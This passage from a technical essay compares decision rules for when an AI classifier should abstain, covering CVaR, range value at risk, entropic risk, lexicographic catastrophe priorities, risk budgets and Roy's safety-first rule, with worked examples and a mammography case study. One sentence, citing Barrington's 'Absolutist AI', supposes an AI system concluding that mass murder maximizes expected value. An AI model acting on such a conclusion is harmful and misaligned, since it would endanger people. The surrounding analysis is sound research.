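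We can now construct a loss that is at least 4^n whenever the nth event occurs. By monotonicity and homogeneity, its risk is at least 4^n × 2^(−n) = 2^n for every n, so the risk is infinite. Yet the loss is finite with probability 1. Its chance of reaching 4^n is 2^(−n), which is a power law with a tail index of 1/2. This tail is only slightly heavier than that of cyber losses, whose index is estimated at 0.6 to 0.7.

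Delbaen points out that the theorem also implies that VaR can't be subadditive, because VaR is finite for every loss and has the other three properties. His solution is to let coherent measures take the value plus infinity, for a position that remains unacceptable however much capital a company sets aside. This is reasonable for a regulator, who can forbid a company to hold the position. For an abstaining system, it means refusing every input on which such an error is possible, however unlikely.

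A finite mean is also close to the minimum requirement. Delbaen (2009), in *Risk Measures for Non-Integrable Random Variables*, shows that under mild conditions on the collection of losses, a risk measure can be finite for all of them only if they all have finite means. Koch-Medina (2014), in *Law-invariant risk measures*, finds that the condition for a convex measure to stay finite and continuous ranges from a finite mean to a bounded loss, depending on the measure.

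### Measures that do single out high stakes

The measures with the stricter conditions include some that give extra weight to rare high-stakes errors, which CVaR at a fixed β does not. To see why, suppose a coherent measure depends only on the probabilities of different losses. By homogeneity, the risk of losing c with probability p is c · g(p), where g(p) is the risk of losing 1 with that probability. The system then abstains when

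g(p) > d/c.

This is Chow's rule with g(p) in place of p. Extra caution increases with the stakes only if g(p)/p keeps rising as p gets smaller. For CVaR at β = 0.99, the ratio rises to 100 as p falls to 1%, then stays at 100 for all smaller p.

Delbaen gives an example of a measure for which the ratio does keep rising. It raises the probability of exceeding each loss to a fixed power between 0 and 1. If the power is 1/2, g(p) = √p and the system abstains when p > (d/c)². With d = 1, the threshold is 1% for a cost of 10, a tenth of Chow's. For a cost of 1,000, it is one in a million, a thousandth of Chow's. Such a measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, including levels arbitrarily close to 1.

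So coherence allows special caution about rare catastrophes but doesn't require it, because the mean is also a coherent measure, with g(p) = p. Someone who prefers the square root still has to explain why a one-in-a-million chance should count as one in a thousand.

The square root also halves the tail index of a heavy-tailed cost, because if P(C > t) falls as t^(−a), its square root falls as t^(−a/2). For a Pareto cost, the measure is therefore infinite whenever a is 2 or less. An error cost with a = 1.5 has a finite mean and a finite CVaR, but its square-root measure is infinite, so a system using that measure would never risk the error.

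Entropic risk takes this further. It is one of the convex measures that Föllmer and Schied (2008) discuss in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, and its formula is

(1/k) log E[e^(kL)],

where k > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion. For a fixed cost, the system abstains when p > (e^(kd) − 1)/(e^(kc) − 1). With k = 0.01 and d = 1, the threshold for a cost of 10 is 9.6%, almost the same as Chow's 10%. For a cost of 1,000, it is about one in 2.2 million, compared with Chow's one in 1,000. This is the pattern that many people would want, with ordinary treatment of small errors and great caution about large ones.

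But entropic risk is infinite for every power-law cost, because e^(kt) grows faster than any power of t. Even with a = 10, which most people would hardly call heavy-tailed, the system would abstain however small p was. Entropic risk can therefore guide decisions only if the designer caps losses, and because of the exponential, it depends on the cap even more than the mean does.

### Range value at risk

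Range value at risk keeps the averaging in CVaR but leaves out the very worst outcomes. It is the average of VaR between two levels, β and a higher level γ that is still below 1:

RVaR(L) = (1/(γ − β)) ∫ VaR_u(L) du (from β to γ).

Chen and colleagues include it among the measures that remain usable when the mean is infinite. It is finite for every loss because its average stops below level 1.

For a fixed cost c above d, the errors in the worst 1 − γ share of outcomes don't count. The system abstains when

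p > (1 − γ) + (γ − β)d/c.

With β = 0.99, γ = 0.9999 and d = 1, the threshold is 0.11% for a cost of 10 and 0.02% for a cost of 100. As the cost increases further, the threshold approaches 0.01% but never goes below it, so the system will accept a 0.005% chance of losing a billion even though the expected loss is 50,000. Range value at risk therefore has the same defect as VaR, but only for less probable catastrophes.

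For infinite-mean costs, γ works much like a cap. Suppose p = 0.001, β = 0.99 and the cost of an error is Pareto with a = 0.7 and θ = 100. Range value at risk is about 40 when γ is 0.9999, 145 when it is 0.99999 and 427 when it is 0.999999. If abstaining costs 100, the system acts when γ is 0.9999 and abstains at the two higher values. Choosing between 0.9999 and 0.99999 means deciding whether to ignore the worst outcome in ten thousand or only the worst in a hundred thousand, and data on past errors can't determine that choice.

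## Conditional value at risk over many decisions

When applied to one input at a time, CVaR amounts to Chow's rule with a lower threshold, whatever the stakes. Banks, however, apply it to a whole loan portfolio, in which small losses average out and one very large loss can dominate the total. An abstaining system also makes many decisions, so CVaR may work better when applied to all of them together.

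A designer can measure either the loss on an input drawn at random from everything the system handles or the total loss over a period, such as a day or a year. These two measures lead to very different rules.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Both derivations start from a formula for choosing financial portfolios. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed in 2000 that

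CVaR_β(L) = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)+]/(1 − β) },

where (L − t)+ is the amount by which the loss L exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't.

Here t is a guess at where the tail begins. A small increase in t raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by P(L > t)/(1 − β) times that amount. The two effects balance when P(L > t) = 1 − β, so the best t is VaR, and one calculation gives both measures. For a 1% chance of losing 100 with β = 0.95, the best t is zero and the formula gives 1/0.05 = 20, which matches the earlier table. Their second paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), covers losses that take only a few values, like most of those below.

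The formula is useful here because, once t is fixed, it contains only an ordinary expectation. A designer can find the best decisions for each t and then choose the best t.

### The loss on a randomly drawn input

Machine-learning researchers usually apply CVaR across examples. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) calls it a common metric in risk-averse machine learning, with uses including reinforcement learning and fairness. The usual estimate is the average of the largest losses in a sample, such as the 500 largest from 10,000 test inputs when β = 0.95.

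Suppose abstaining always costs d and every error costs at least d. For any t between 0 and d, abstaining on input x contributes d − t to the expectation in the formula. Acting contributes p(x)(c(x) − t), because a correct action costs nothing and an error always costs more than t. The system should choose the smaller contribution on each input, so the lowest value it can reach for a given t is

t + E[min(d − t, p(x)(c(x) − t))]/(1 − β).

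Both terms inside the minimum are straight lines in t. The smaller of two straight lines is a concave function, and averaging concave functions or adding t keeps the result concave. A concave function on an interval is lowest at one of the ends, so there are only two candidates:

- At t = 0, the system compares p(x)c(x) with d, which is Chow's rule. The value is R/(1 − β), where R is the expected loss per input under Chow's rule.
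- At t = d, abstaining contributes zero, so the system abstains on everything. The value is d.

Values of t outside this range only make the result worse. The best policy is therefore Chow's rule if R is at most (1 − β)d, and abstaining on every input if R is larger. (If some errors cost less than abstaining, the function may not be concave and other policies can be best.)

Suppose abstaining has a cost of d = 1. On 99% of inputs, the chance of error is 1% and an error costs 10. On the other 1%, the chance of error is 0.1% and an error costs 5,000. Chow's rule acts on the first kind, with an expected loss of 0.1, and abstains on the second, where acting has an expected loss of 5. Its average loss is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109. Errors and abstentions together make up less than 5% of outcomes, so with β = 0.95 the CVaR is 0.109/0.05 = 2.18. Abstaining on everything has a CVaR of 1 and is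 the better policy by this measure.

The rare inputs barely affect this result. Chow's rule already abstains on them, so R would be the same if their errors cost five billion. Routine errors contribute 0.099 of the 0.109, so the system abstains on all routine inputs because of errors that cost 10 each. If β is below 0.891, the best policy is Chow's rule again. No value of β makes the system more cautious about the rare inputs while it still handles the routine ones.

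Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, found a similar result for classifiers that must always answer. If every error has a loss of 1, CVaR is the average loss divided by 1 − β, up to a maximum of 1. The classifier with the lowest average loss therefore also has the lowest CVaR. To avoid this, they choose at random among several classifiers and average the loss on each input over that choice, so that errors need not all fall on the same inputs.

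Averaging the loss on each input before computing CVaR gives an abstaining system no reason to depart from Chow's rule. The expected loss is p(x)c(x) for acting and d for abstaining, and Chow's rule chooses the smaller on every input. By monotonicity, it therefore has the lowest CVaR at every β.

### The total loss over a period

Adding up losses over a period gives a more useful rule. Let S be the total loss from all other decisions in the period, and let v be its VaR. Assume errors are independent. If the system abstains on one more input, the total is S + d, and CVaR rises by d.

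If the system acts, the total is S + c with probability p and S otherwise. Setting t = v in the formula gives

CVaR_β(S) + p · E[(S + c − v)+ − (S − v)+]/(1 − β).

The true CVaR cannot be higher than this, since it is the minimum over all t. When p is small, the best t hardly moves and the two are almost equal. The system should therefore abstain when

p · E[(S + c − v)+ − (S − v)+]/(1 − β) > d.

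The new rule multiplies the pc on the left of Chow's rule by a weight that depends on how an error would affect the total. A small error matters only if the period is already in its worst 1 − β share, which happens with probability 1 − β, so dividing by 1 − β gives a weight of about 1. An error large enough to push any period past v counts almost in full every time, so its weight approaches 1/(1 − β). Between these extremes, the weight rises steadily with c.

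An example system handles 9,900 routine inputs and 100 rare ones per period, with d = 1 and β = 0.99. A routine input has a 1% chance of an error costing 10, and a rare one has a 1-in-100,000 chance of an error costing 5,000. The routine errors cost 990 per period on average, and their VaR is about 1,230. The table shows the weight on errors of different sizes for this system.

| Cost of an error | Weight | Chow threshold | Threshold with the weight |
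|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 10% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1% | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 76 | 0.1% | 0.0013% |
| 5,000 | 95 | 0.02% | 0.0002% |

Chow's rule acts on every input, because the expected loss is 0.1 on a routine input and 0.05 on a rare one. The CVaR rule raises these figures to 0.106 and 4.8, so the system still acts on the routine inputs but abstains on the rare ones. These abstentions lower the CVaR of the total from about 1,740 to 1,360.

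This is the selective caution that single-input CVaR lacks. An error receives extra weight once it is large compared with the gap between an average period and v, which is 240 here. However, the system incurs 100 per period in abstention costs for this extra caution, to avoid an expected loss of only 5.

A company might accept that price if a loss of 5,000 would bankrupt it. But bankruptcy has further costs, and if the designer includes them in c(x), Chow's rule may already lead to abstaining. CVaR adds something only if large total losses are bad beyond all the costs they cause.

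### More decisions, less caution

The rule also depends on how many decisions the designer counts together. The next table keeps the same mix of inputs and compares two policies that both act on all routine inputs.

| Decisions per period | CVaR if the system abstains on rare inputs | CVaR if it acts on them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,360 | 1,740 |
| 100,000 | 11,700 | 14,900 |
| 1 million | 112,000 | 107,000 |
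| 100 million | 10.9 million | 10.0 million |

With 10,000 times as many decisions, the system should act on the rare inputs again. It receives a million of them per period, and abstaining on all of them adds a million to the loss. Acting on them leads to about ten errors, for an expected loss of 50,000, and raises CVaR by less than 80,000. The loss of 5,000 from a single error is now small compared with the ordinary variation in the total, so most of the extra weight CVaR gave it has disappeared.

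With a million decisions, the condition for a single input can't determine the best policy, because the effect of acting on one rare input depends on what the system does with the others. If it abstains on all the others, acting on one more adds 2.7 to CVaR, so it should abstain, but if it acts on all the others, acting on one more adds only 0.36, so it should act. Checking one input at a time therefore supports whichever policy the designer has already adopted. The designer has to compare the totals to see that acting is better.

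So the same system, facing the same input with the same chance of error, should abstain if the designer counts losses by the day and act if the designer counts them by the year. The choice also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose 10,000 customers each use the system for 10,000 decisions. A customer who bears the losses would want it to abstain on rare inputs, while a vendor who bears everyone's losses would want it to act. I think losses should be counted per customer when the vendor doesn't compensate customers, since one customer's ruin isn't offset by the others' good luck. But that judgment depends on who bears the loss, which CVaR doesn't take into account.

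### Errors that happen together

This averaging relies on independent errors, which is doubtful for software. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so an unusual event can make them all fail at once. If 10,000 customers' systems always erred on the same occasions, the total loss would be 10,000 times one customer's loss and, by positive homogeneity, its CVaR would be 10,000 times one customer's CVaR. The total CVaR would then be 13.6 million for abstaining on rare inputs and 17.4 million for acting, and the system should abstain regardless of the number of customers.

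Dependence also changes the treatment of small errors. A small error of cost c adds c to the tail only when it occurs in a bad period, so its contribution to CVaR is roughly

pc · P(S > v given an error)/(1 − β).

Since P(S > v) is about 1 − β, the weight on pc is the probability of the error in a bad period divided by its probability in an average period. If a data outage makes a routine error five times as likely in the worst 1% of periods, the weight is 5, and the abstention threshold for a cost of 10 falls from 10% to 2%. This can justify more abstention on ordinary inputs that tend to go wrong together, but it gives no extra weight to an input just because it is rare.

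### Losses that don't average out

Making the fleet larger also doesn't reduce the risk when the mean cost of an error is infinite. CVaR is then infinite at every fleet size, so the risk has to be measured with the VaR of the total instead.

If errors on rare inputs in the same system instead have a Pareto cost with a = 0.7 and θ = 100, the system should switch from acting to abstaining as the number of decisions grows, the reverse of the result with finite costs. With 10,000 decisions per period, the chance of any rare error is 0.1%, and VaR of the total is 1,230 if the system acts on the rare inputs and 1,330 if it abstains, so it should act. With 100 million decisions, there are about ten rare errors per period if the system acts, and the chance that the largest of them costs more than t is about 10(θ/t)^0.7. This equals 1% when t is about 1.9 million. Abstaining costs only a million,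 so the system should abstain.

This is because total losses over n decisions again grow roughly as n^(1/a). With a = 0.7, making 10,000 times as many decisions raises total VaR about 500,000-fold and VaR per decision more than 50-fold.

Chen and colleagues explain that pooling such losses backfires because each member bears losses more often, which outweighs bearing less of each one. They also prove that this can't happen when identically distributed losses have a finite mean. Unless the losses are always equal to one another, there is some level that their average is less likely to exceed than a single loss is.

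Averaging can work slowly even when the mean is finite. If a is between 1 and 2, the per-decision gap between VaR and the mean shrinks roughly as n^(1/a − 1) once n is large. With 10,000 times as many decisions, the gap falls by a factor of 100 if tails are thin, but by 22 when a = 1.5 and only 2.3 when a = 1.1.

### A case study in mammography

*Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021, revised 2026) applies CVaR to the yearly losses of a medical classifier. The classifier either flags a mammogram for further tests or clears it, with no option to abstain, and the question is how likely cancer must be before it flags. This is close to the abstention problem because flagging has a modest cost, while clearing risks a large one.

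They assume that costs vary across scenarios, which might be normal operations, a shortage of supplies or an epidemic. In each scenario, the loss is the expected number of false positives times their cost, plus the expected number of missed cases times theirs. If c_FP and c_FN are the costs of a false positive and a missed case, a system that minimizes expected loss flags a patient when the probability of disease is above

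c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN),

with both costs averaged over all scenarios. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki prove that the threshold with the lowest CVaR has the same form, but with the costs averaged over only the worst 1 − β share of scenarios. For a system that can abstain at a constant cost d, the corresponding threshold is d/c, with c averaged over the worst scenarios.

Greater risk aversion therefore doesn't always change the decision. If a bad scenario multiplies both costs by the same factor, their ratio stays the same, and so does the threshold at every β. For an abstaining system, this would happen if a crisis made errors three times as costly and human reviewers three times as expensive.

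When the ratio varies, the threshold can move in either direction as β rises. In the paper's hospital example, a shortage makes false positives especially harmful, while an epidemic makes missed cases especially harmful. As the hospital becomes more risk-averse, it may first flag fewer patients to save supplies, then flag many more once the tail has narrowed to the epidemic scenarios.

The mammography study covers a screening service with 50,000 examinations a year, where 0.8% of patients have cancer, and a diagnostic clinic with 6,000 examinations, where 15% do. A false positive costs $1,191 in screening and $2,516 in the clinic. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid malpractice claim, which costs $250,000 in screening and $500,000 in the clinic before adjustments for each scenario. They generate 1,000 scenarios, set β = 0.95, and average the results over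 100 repetitions.

The main comparison is with thresholds that maximize accuracy, which have a CVaR 77% above the minimum in screening and 297% above it in the clinic. A threshold that minimizes expected loss is a fairer comparison, because accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed cancer as equally bad. Cancers are so rare in screening that a classifier can be highly accurate by clearing almost everyone, and the accuracy-maximizing threshold finds only about 1% of them.

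| | Lowest CVaR | Lowest expected loss | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: excess CVaR | 0 | 51% | 77% |
| Screening: patients flagged | 15.9% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Screening: cancers found | 67% | 16% | 1% |
| Clinic: excess CVaR | 0 | 74% | 297% |
| Clinic: patients flagged | 71.0% | 36.8% | 11.9% |
| Clinic: cancers found | 98% | 86% | 61% |

In the clinic, taking costs into account removes three quarters of the excess. Some excess remains in both settings because the ratio of the cost of a missed cancer to the cost of a false positive is higher in the tail than on average. The ratio is about 10 on average, but 82 in the worst screening scenarios and 44 in the worst clinic scenarios.

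Lowering the tail risk in this way raises the expected loss. In screening, moving from the expected-loss threshold to the CVaR threshold produces roughly 7,300 more false alarms and 200 fewer missed cancers a year. On the study's figures, the expected annual loss rises from about $4.5 million to $10.9 million. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki find that if an insurer required this change, a screening provider that had minimized expected loss would be worse off overall, even after counting the savings in capital and the benefits of insurance. They therefore recommend flexible thresholds for such providers.

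The expected-loss threshold misses 84% of cancers, which few people would want from a screening programme. I think it misses so many mainly because c_FN is too low. The study counts only what the provider pays, and 98% of missed cancers lead to no payment, so a missed cancer in screening counts as only about $12,000 on average. If the harm to the patient raised this to about $100,000, minimizing expected loss would give almost the same threshold as CVaR does. CVaR's extra caution may be right, but an accurate cost would justify it without any aversion to tail risk.

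The model also leaves out the tail risk from variation in the number of errors, because it uses expected numbers and lets only costs vary between scenarios. At the CVaR threshold, the clinic expects 0.3 paid claims for missed cancers a year. Most years would have none, and an occasional year would have a claim for hundreds of thousands of dollars. For rare high-stakes errors, this variation can matter more than variation in their average cost.

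### When the system changes its plan

Over a sequence of decisions, a system that minimizes CVaR can also choose a plan because it has the lowest CVaR, then abandon it because a different action now has the lowest CVaR. Suppose a hard case arrives on 1% of days. Acting on it has a 1% chance of an error costing 50, and abstaining costs 1. In the morning, with β = 0.99, CVaR is the average loss on the worst 1% of days, which are exactly those with a hard case. That average is 0.5 if the system acts and 1 if it abstains, so it plans to act.

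When a hard case arrives, the system recalculates CVaR. The worst 1% of outcomes now consists entirely of errors, so acting has a CVaR of 50 and the system abstains, even though the only new information is that one of the cases it planned for has occurred. By the CVaR criterion used to make the plan, the result is twice as bad as the plan.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, compare this "fixed" use of CVaR with two versions that avoid such reversals. In the nested version, the system calculates CVaR for the last step, adds the result to the loss at the step before, calculates CVaR again, and repeats this back to the first step. The precommitted version keeps measuring CVaR over the whole sequence from the starting point and adjusts the tail level as events unfold.

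The nested version is consistent but loses the benefit of averaging. Gagne and Dayan consider a gamble that wins 1 with probability 90% and loses 1 with probability 10%. If the tail is the worst 10% of outcomes, nested CVaR treats each gamble as a certain loss of 1. Twenty gambles then count as a loss of 20, although the expected gain is 16. For independent decisions, nested CVaR is the sum of the separate CVaRs, so the single-input rule applies to each input again. In the example with 9,900 routine inputs and 100 rare ones, the system would abstain on all 10,000, for a total loss of 10,000. Acting on all of them has an expected loss of 995.

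The precommitted version keeps the benefit of averaging, but its decisions depend on past luck. In one of Gagne and Dayan's simulations, an agent has to pass a lava pit on the way to its goal. The precommitted agent takes a fairly risky route at first and, if it is lucky enough to survive, stays further from the pit later on.

The same thing happens with abstention. Suppose only one decision remains in the period, on a rare input, and the plan's VaR is 1,330. If losses so far are 1,400, the period is already in the tail and every further loss counts in full. The system follows Chow's rule and acts, because the expected loss of 0.05 is below the abstention cost of 1. If losses so far are 1,000, the system should abstain, even at an abstention cost of 300, because the total would stay below 1,330 and add nothing to the tail, while an error would push it to 6,000. The input, the chance of error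 and the harm from an error are the same in both cases, and only the earlier losses differ.

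## Putting catastrophe first: lexicographic rules and probability cut-offs

With finite costs, every rule discussed so far lets a system risk a disaster if the cost of abstaining is high enough. Someone who thinks that no amount of saved time makes up for a death may want a rule that forbids that risk, however high the cost of abstaining.

### The lexicographic rule

Let r(x) be the probability that acting on input x causes a catastrophe, meaning an error that is irreparable or so harmful that ordinary gains can't make up for it. In this section, p(x)c(x) covers only ordinary errors. A lexicographic rule picks the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and uses ordinary costs only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

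If abstaining carries no risk of catastrophe, acting ties with it only when r(x) is exactly zero. The system therefore follows Chow's rule when r(x) = 0 and abstains on every other input, however small the risk.

The lexicographic rule violates continuity, one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility. A correct action is better than abstaining, and abstaining is better than a catastrophe. Continuity then implies that a gamble between the correct action and the catastrophe is better than abstaining if the probability of catastrophe is above zero but small enough. If a catastrophe has a finite cost K, any probability below d/K is small enough, but under the lexicographic rule no probability above zero is small enough.

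A lexicographic rule violates continuity but satisfies the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that someone who satisfies all the axioms except continuity still acts as if maximizing expected utility, but with several utilities ranked by priority. Peter Fishburn surveyed such orderings in 1974. The rule discussed here has two utilities, one for catastrophe and, ranked below it, one for ordinary costs. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) uses the same approach to defend absolute moral rules, keeping most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework but allowing violations of continuity.

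Giving catastrophe an infinite cost leads to the same refusals as the lexicographic rule but, as with infinite-mean costs, it can't rank risks of different sizes. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If a death is infinitely bad, all three have the same expected utility, so the doctor may choose any of them. The lexicographic rule requires the third. This difference matters for an abstaining system when abstaining is also dangerous, because the system then has to compare two risks.

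### Absolute rules and small risks

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about moral prohibitions, such as the one against killing innocent people. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be acting on purpose. The problem is how sure one must be that the skier isn't innocent before shooting.

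Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every view that gives one consideration absolute priority over another, and finds three possible answers:

- **Accept no risk.** Almost any act might break some forgotten promise, so a person who must never risk breaking a promise can't do anything.
- **Apply the priority only to certainties.** Almost nothing is certain, so the priority almost never matters.
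- **Set a threshold.** The priority applies only when the probability of a violation is high enough.

Accepting no risk is just as paralysing for software. Neural classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, whose outputs are always above zero. If one of the possible errors is catastrophic, a strictly lexicographic system that uses these probabilities as they are will abstain on every input.

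One way out is to give priority only to things the decision-maker can be sure about. The doctrine of double effect, for example, forbids intentional harm to the innocent but sometimes allows harm as a side effect. A pilot may not know whether his bombs will kill civilians but may still know that he doesn't intend them to. Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain even of their own intentions. Huemer adds that someone who intends to harm a particular person may still be unsure whether that person is innocent.

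Software allows a better version of this idea, because a filter can reliably block a specific command, such as one that deletes backups. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues for training AI systems with absolute constraints on certain acts. One of his reasons is that if a system concludes that mass murder would maximize expected value, it might be right, but it is more likely to be badly misaligned. This is a good reason to distrust the system's estimates when they favor something terrible. But designers can only ban acts they can identify in advance, so a ban doesn't help when the dangerous act is an ordinary one, like calling a scan normal.

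### A cut-off for each input

Huemer's threshold leads to a simple rule for abstaining. The system abstains when r(x) is above a probability cut-off ε, and otherwise ignores the possibility of catastrophe and applies Chow's rule to ordinary costs. (The VaR rule for a single input is a cut-off of this kind.)

The trouble is that small risks add up. Suppose ε is one in a million and the system acts on a million inputs, each with a risk just below the cut-off. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

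1 − (1 − 10^(−6))^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

At 10,000 such inputs a day, the system reaches a million in 100 days. If catastrophes tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower, but the expected number is still about one.

Jackson and Smith make this objection with a second skier. Suppose one may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5%, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. One may shoot either skier alone, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%. Huemer says this violates the principle that "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

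The VaR rule led to the same contradiction, accepting each step of a ten-step task but rejecting the task as a whole.

Huemer's example of criminal trials suggests that the 63% risk is the one that matters. If courts can convict on less than absolute certainty, each judge may stay within the permitted risk, but the legislators who set up the courts know that some innocent people will go to prison. The designer of an automated system is in the legislators' position, because deploying a system that will handle a million inputs is a single decision.

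Like the VaR rule, the cut-off ignores how bad the catastrophe is, so it is laxer than Chow's rule for the worst catastrophes.

### Defences of absolute priority

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that theories with absolute priorities can still give satisfactory guidance about risk. According to Martin Smith, who builds on this work, Lee-Stronach uses ranked utilities to compare dangerous options and treats sufficiently small risks as negligible. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists eight works that defend absolute rules by ignoring small chances of violating them. A system that makes millions of decisions faces a more immediate problem than whether one may ever ignore tiny probabilities, because individually negligible risks add up to a non-negligible one.

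Martin Smith recognizes that ignoring small risks could lead to contradiction, because risks that are each negligible can add up to one that isn't. He proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how probable it is. If outcomes are ranked by abnormality, "at least one of these things happens" is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them, so negligible risks remain negligible however many are combined. But an operator who expects about one catastrophe per million inputs can't treat that risk as negligible just because each catastrophe would be abnormal.

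Another defence does not require priority to be infinite. Martin Smith explains that a death must be infinitely bad to outweigh any number of headaches only if every headache adds the same amount of harm. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) likewise argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* that ordinary expected utility theory is enough to answer the critics.

Suppose an abstaining system counts ordinary losses as at most M in total, however many there are, and a catastrophe as K, which is larger than M. A certain catastrophe is then worse than any amount of ordinary loss. If M is one million and K is 100 million, the system never accepts a risk of catastrophe above M/K, or 1%, but it accepts a smaller risk when doing so avoids enough ordinary loss.

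This is still an expected-cost rule, and it satisfies continuity. It has the same drawback as bounded utility, because a system that has already inconvenienced a great many people would have little reason to avoid inconveniencing more.

### A budget for the whole deployment

A designer can avoid the accumulation problem by limiting the expected number of catastrophes over all the inputs in a period to at most b. The probability of at least one catastrophe can't exceed this expected number, so it is also at most b, whether or not the risks are independent.

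Let y(x) = 1 if the system acts on x and 0 if it abstains, with values in between for acting at random with that probability. The designer minimizes ordinary costs within the budget:

minimize Σ [y(x)p(x)c(x) + (1 − y(x))d]

subject to Σ y(x)r(x) ≤ b.

The standard method for such problems is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0. Leaving out terms that don't depend on y, the designer then minimizes

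Σ y(x)[p(x)c(x) + λr(x) − d].

Each input now has its own term, so the system should act when the bracket is negative and abstain when

p(x)c(x) + λr(x) > d.

This is Chow's rule with a cost of λ for each catastrophe. If the system would exceed the budget by acting wherever ordinary costs favour it, λ is set so that the system uses exactly its budget, choosing at random between acting and abstaining on borderline inputs if necessary. Otherwise λ is zero.

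No other policy within the budget has lower ordinary costs. The policy above minimizes ordinary costs plus λ times the expected number of catastrophes, so this total is at least as high for any other policy. If λ is positive, a policy within the budget also has no more expected catastrophes than the policy above, so its ordinary costs must be at least as high. If λ is zero, the total is just the ordinary costs, so the same conclusion follows.

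Suppose a system handles a million inputs a year. For each input, abstaining has a loss of 1 and acting has an expected ordinary loss of 0.1, so acting reduces the ordinary loss by 0.9. The risk of catastrophe is one in a billion for each of 900,000 safe inputs, one in 10 million for each of 99,000 medium-risk inputs and one in 100,000 for each of 1,000 dangerous inputs.

| Budget b | Inputs on which the system acts | Implied price λ |
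|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 56% of safe inputs | 900 million |
| 0.5% | all safe and 41% of medium-risk inputs | 9 million |
| 2% | all safe and medium-risk, and 92% of dangerous inputs | 90,000 |
| 3% | all inputs | 0 |

Like a cap on average risk, a budget implicitly sets a value on avoiding a catastrophe. The designer never chose this value and may be surprised by it. The budgets of 0.5% and 2% both sound cautious, but the 2% budget values avoiding a catastrophe only a hundredth as much as the 0.5% budget does.

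The price λ is finite for any positive budget b. Abstaining on all n inputs costs nd and carries no risk of catastrophe. The best policy minimizes ordinary costs plus λ times expected catastrophes, so its total is at most nd. When the budget binds, expected catastrophes equal b, so λb is at most nd. This limits λ to nd/b, which is 200 million here for a budget of 0.5%. Any positive budget therefore gives up the absolute priority of avoiding catastrophe, and only a budget of zero restores the lexicographic rule.

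The condition for acting can also be written as

r(x) < (d − p(x)c(x))/λ.

If acting saves the same amount on every input, this rule is a cut-off that depends on the number of inputs. If the savings vary, the acceptable risk on each input is proportional to its savings, which a fixed ε doesn't allow. Suppose abstaining costs 100 on an urgent input with a 2-in-a-million risk, and 0.01 on each of 100 trivial inputs with a 0.9-in-a-million risk. Ignoring ordinary errors, a system with a cut-off of one in a million abstains on the urgent input and acts on all the trivial ones, which together carry 45 times the risk and save a hundredth as much.

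Budgets also share the main defect of those caps, because the system's decision on one input depends on unrelated inputs. Suppose business falls to a quarter of its usual level in the example with a 0.5% budget. The budget now lets the system act on 92% of the dangerous inputs, all of which it refused before. The implied price of a catastrophe falls from 9 million to 90,000, even though a catastrophe is as bad as ever. A designer can prevent this by using a budget once, for a typical year, to find λ and then keeping λ fixed, but that is just Chow's rule with an explicit cost for catastrophe.

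### Roy's safety-first rule

In *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952), the economist A. D. Roy proposed a different way to prioritize avoiding disaster. An investor chooses a loss T that would be disastrous, then picks the portfolio with the lowest probability of losing more than T. Unlike the lexicographic rule above, safety-first defines disaster by the total loss, so ordinary costs can also add up to a disaster.

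Suppose a company fails if it loses more than 500 in a month. It receives 1,000 inputs that month. Abstaining on an input costs 1, and acting on one has a 1-in-100,000 chance of an error that would ruin the company. There are no other errors. Abstaining on every input would cost 1,000 and ruin the company. The safety-first policy is to abstain on 500 inputs and act on the other 500, which has about a 0.5% chance of ruin. Even if no error occurs, the company loses 500, the most it can lose without failing.

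If the company can afford to lose 2,000, the safety-first policy is to abstain on everything. The company pays 1,000 to remove a 1% chance of ruin, which implies that survival is worth at least 100,000, or 50 times what it can afford to lose. Survival may be worth that much to the owners and customers, but the rule would require the same payment even if the chance of ruin were a thousand times smaller.

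Roy assumed that investors know only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their returns. For a loss L and a disaster level T above μ, Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(L ≥ T) ≤ σ²/(T − μ)²,

and Roy minimized this kind of bound. The bound is useless for a Pareto cost with a tail index of 2 or less, because σ is infinite. The rule itself still works, since the probability of exceeding T is well defined for any tail.

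### Priorities in learning agents

Software agents often have to plan many steps ahead, and an action that is safe now may lead to danger later. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. Lexicographic versions rank several reward functions by priority.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, give a planning algorithm for such problems. It also allows slack, a small sacrifice on one objective for the sake of the next. With avoiding catastrophe as the first objective and ordinary cost as the second, the algorithm works as follows:

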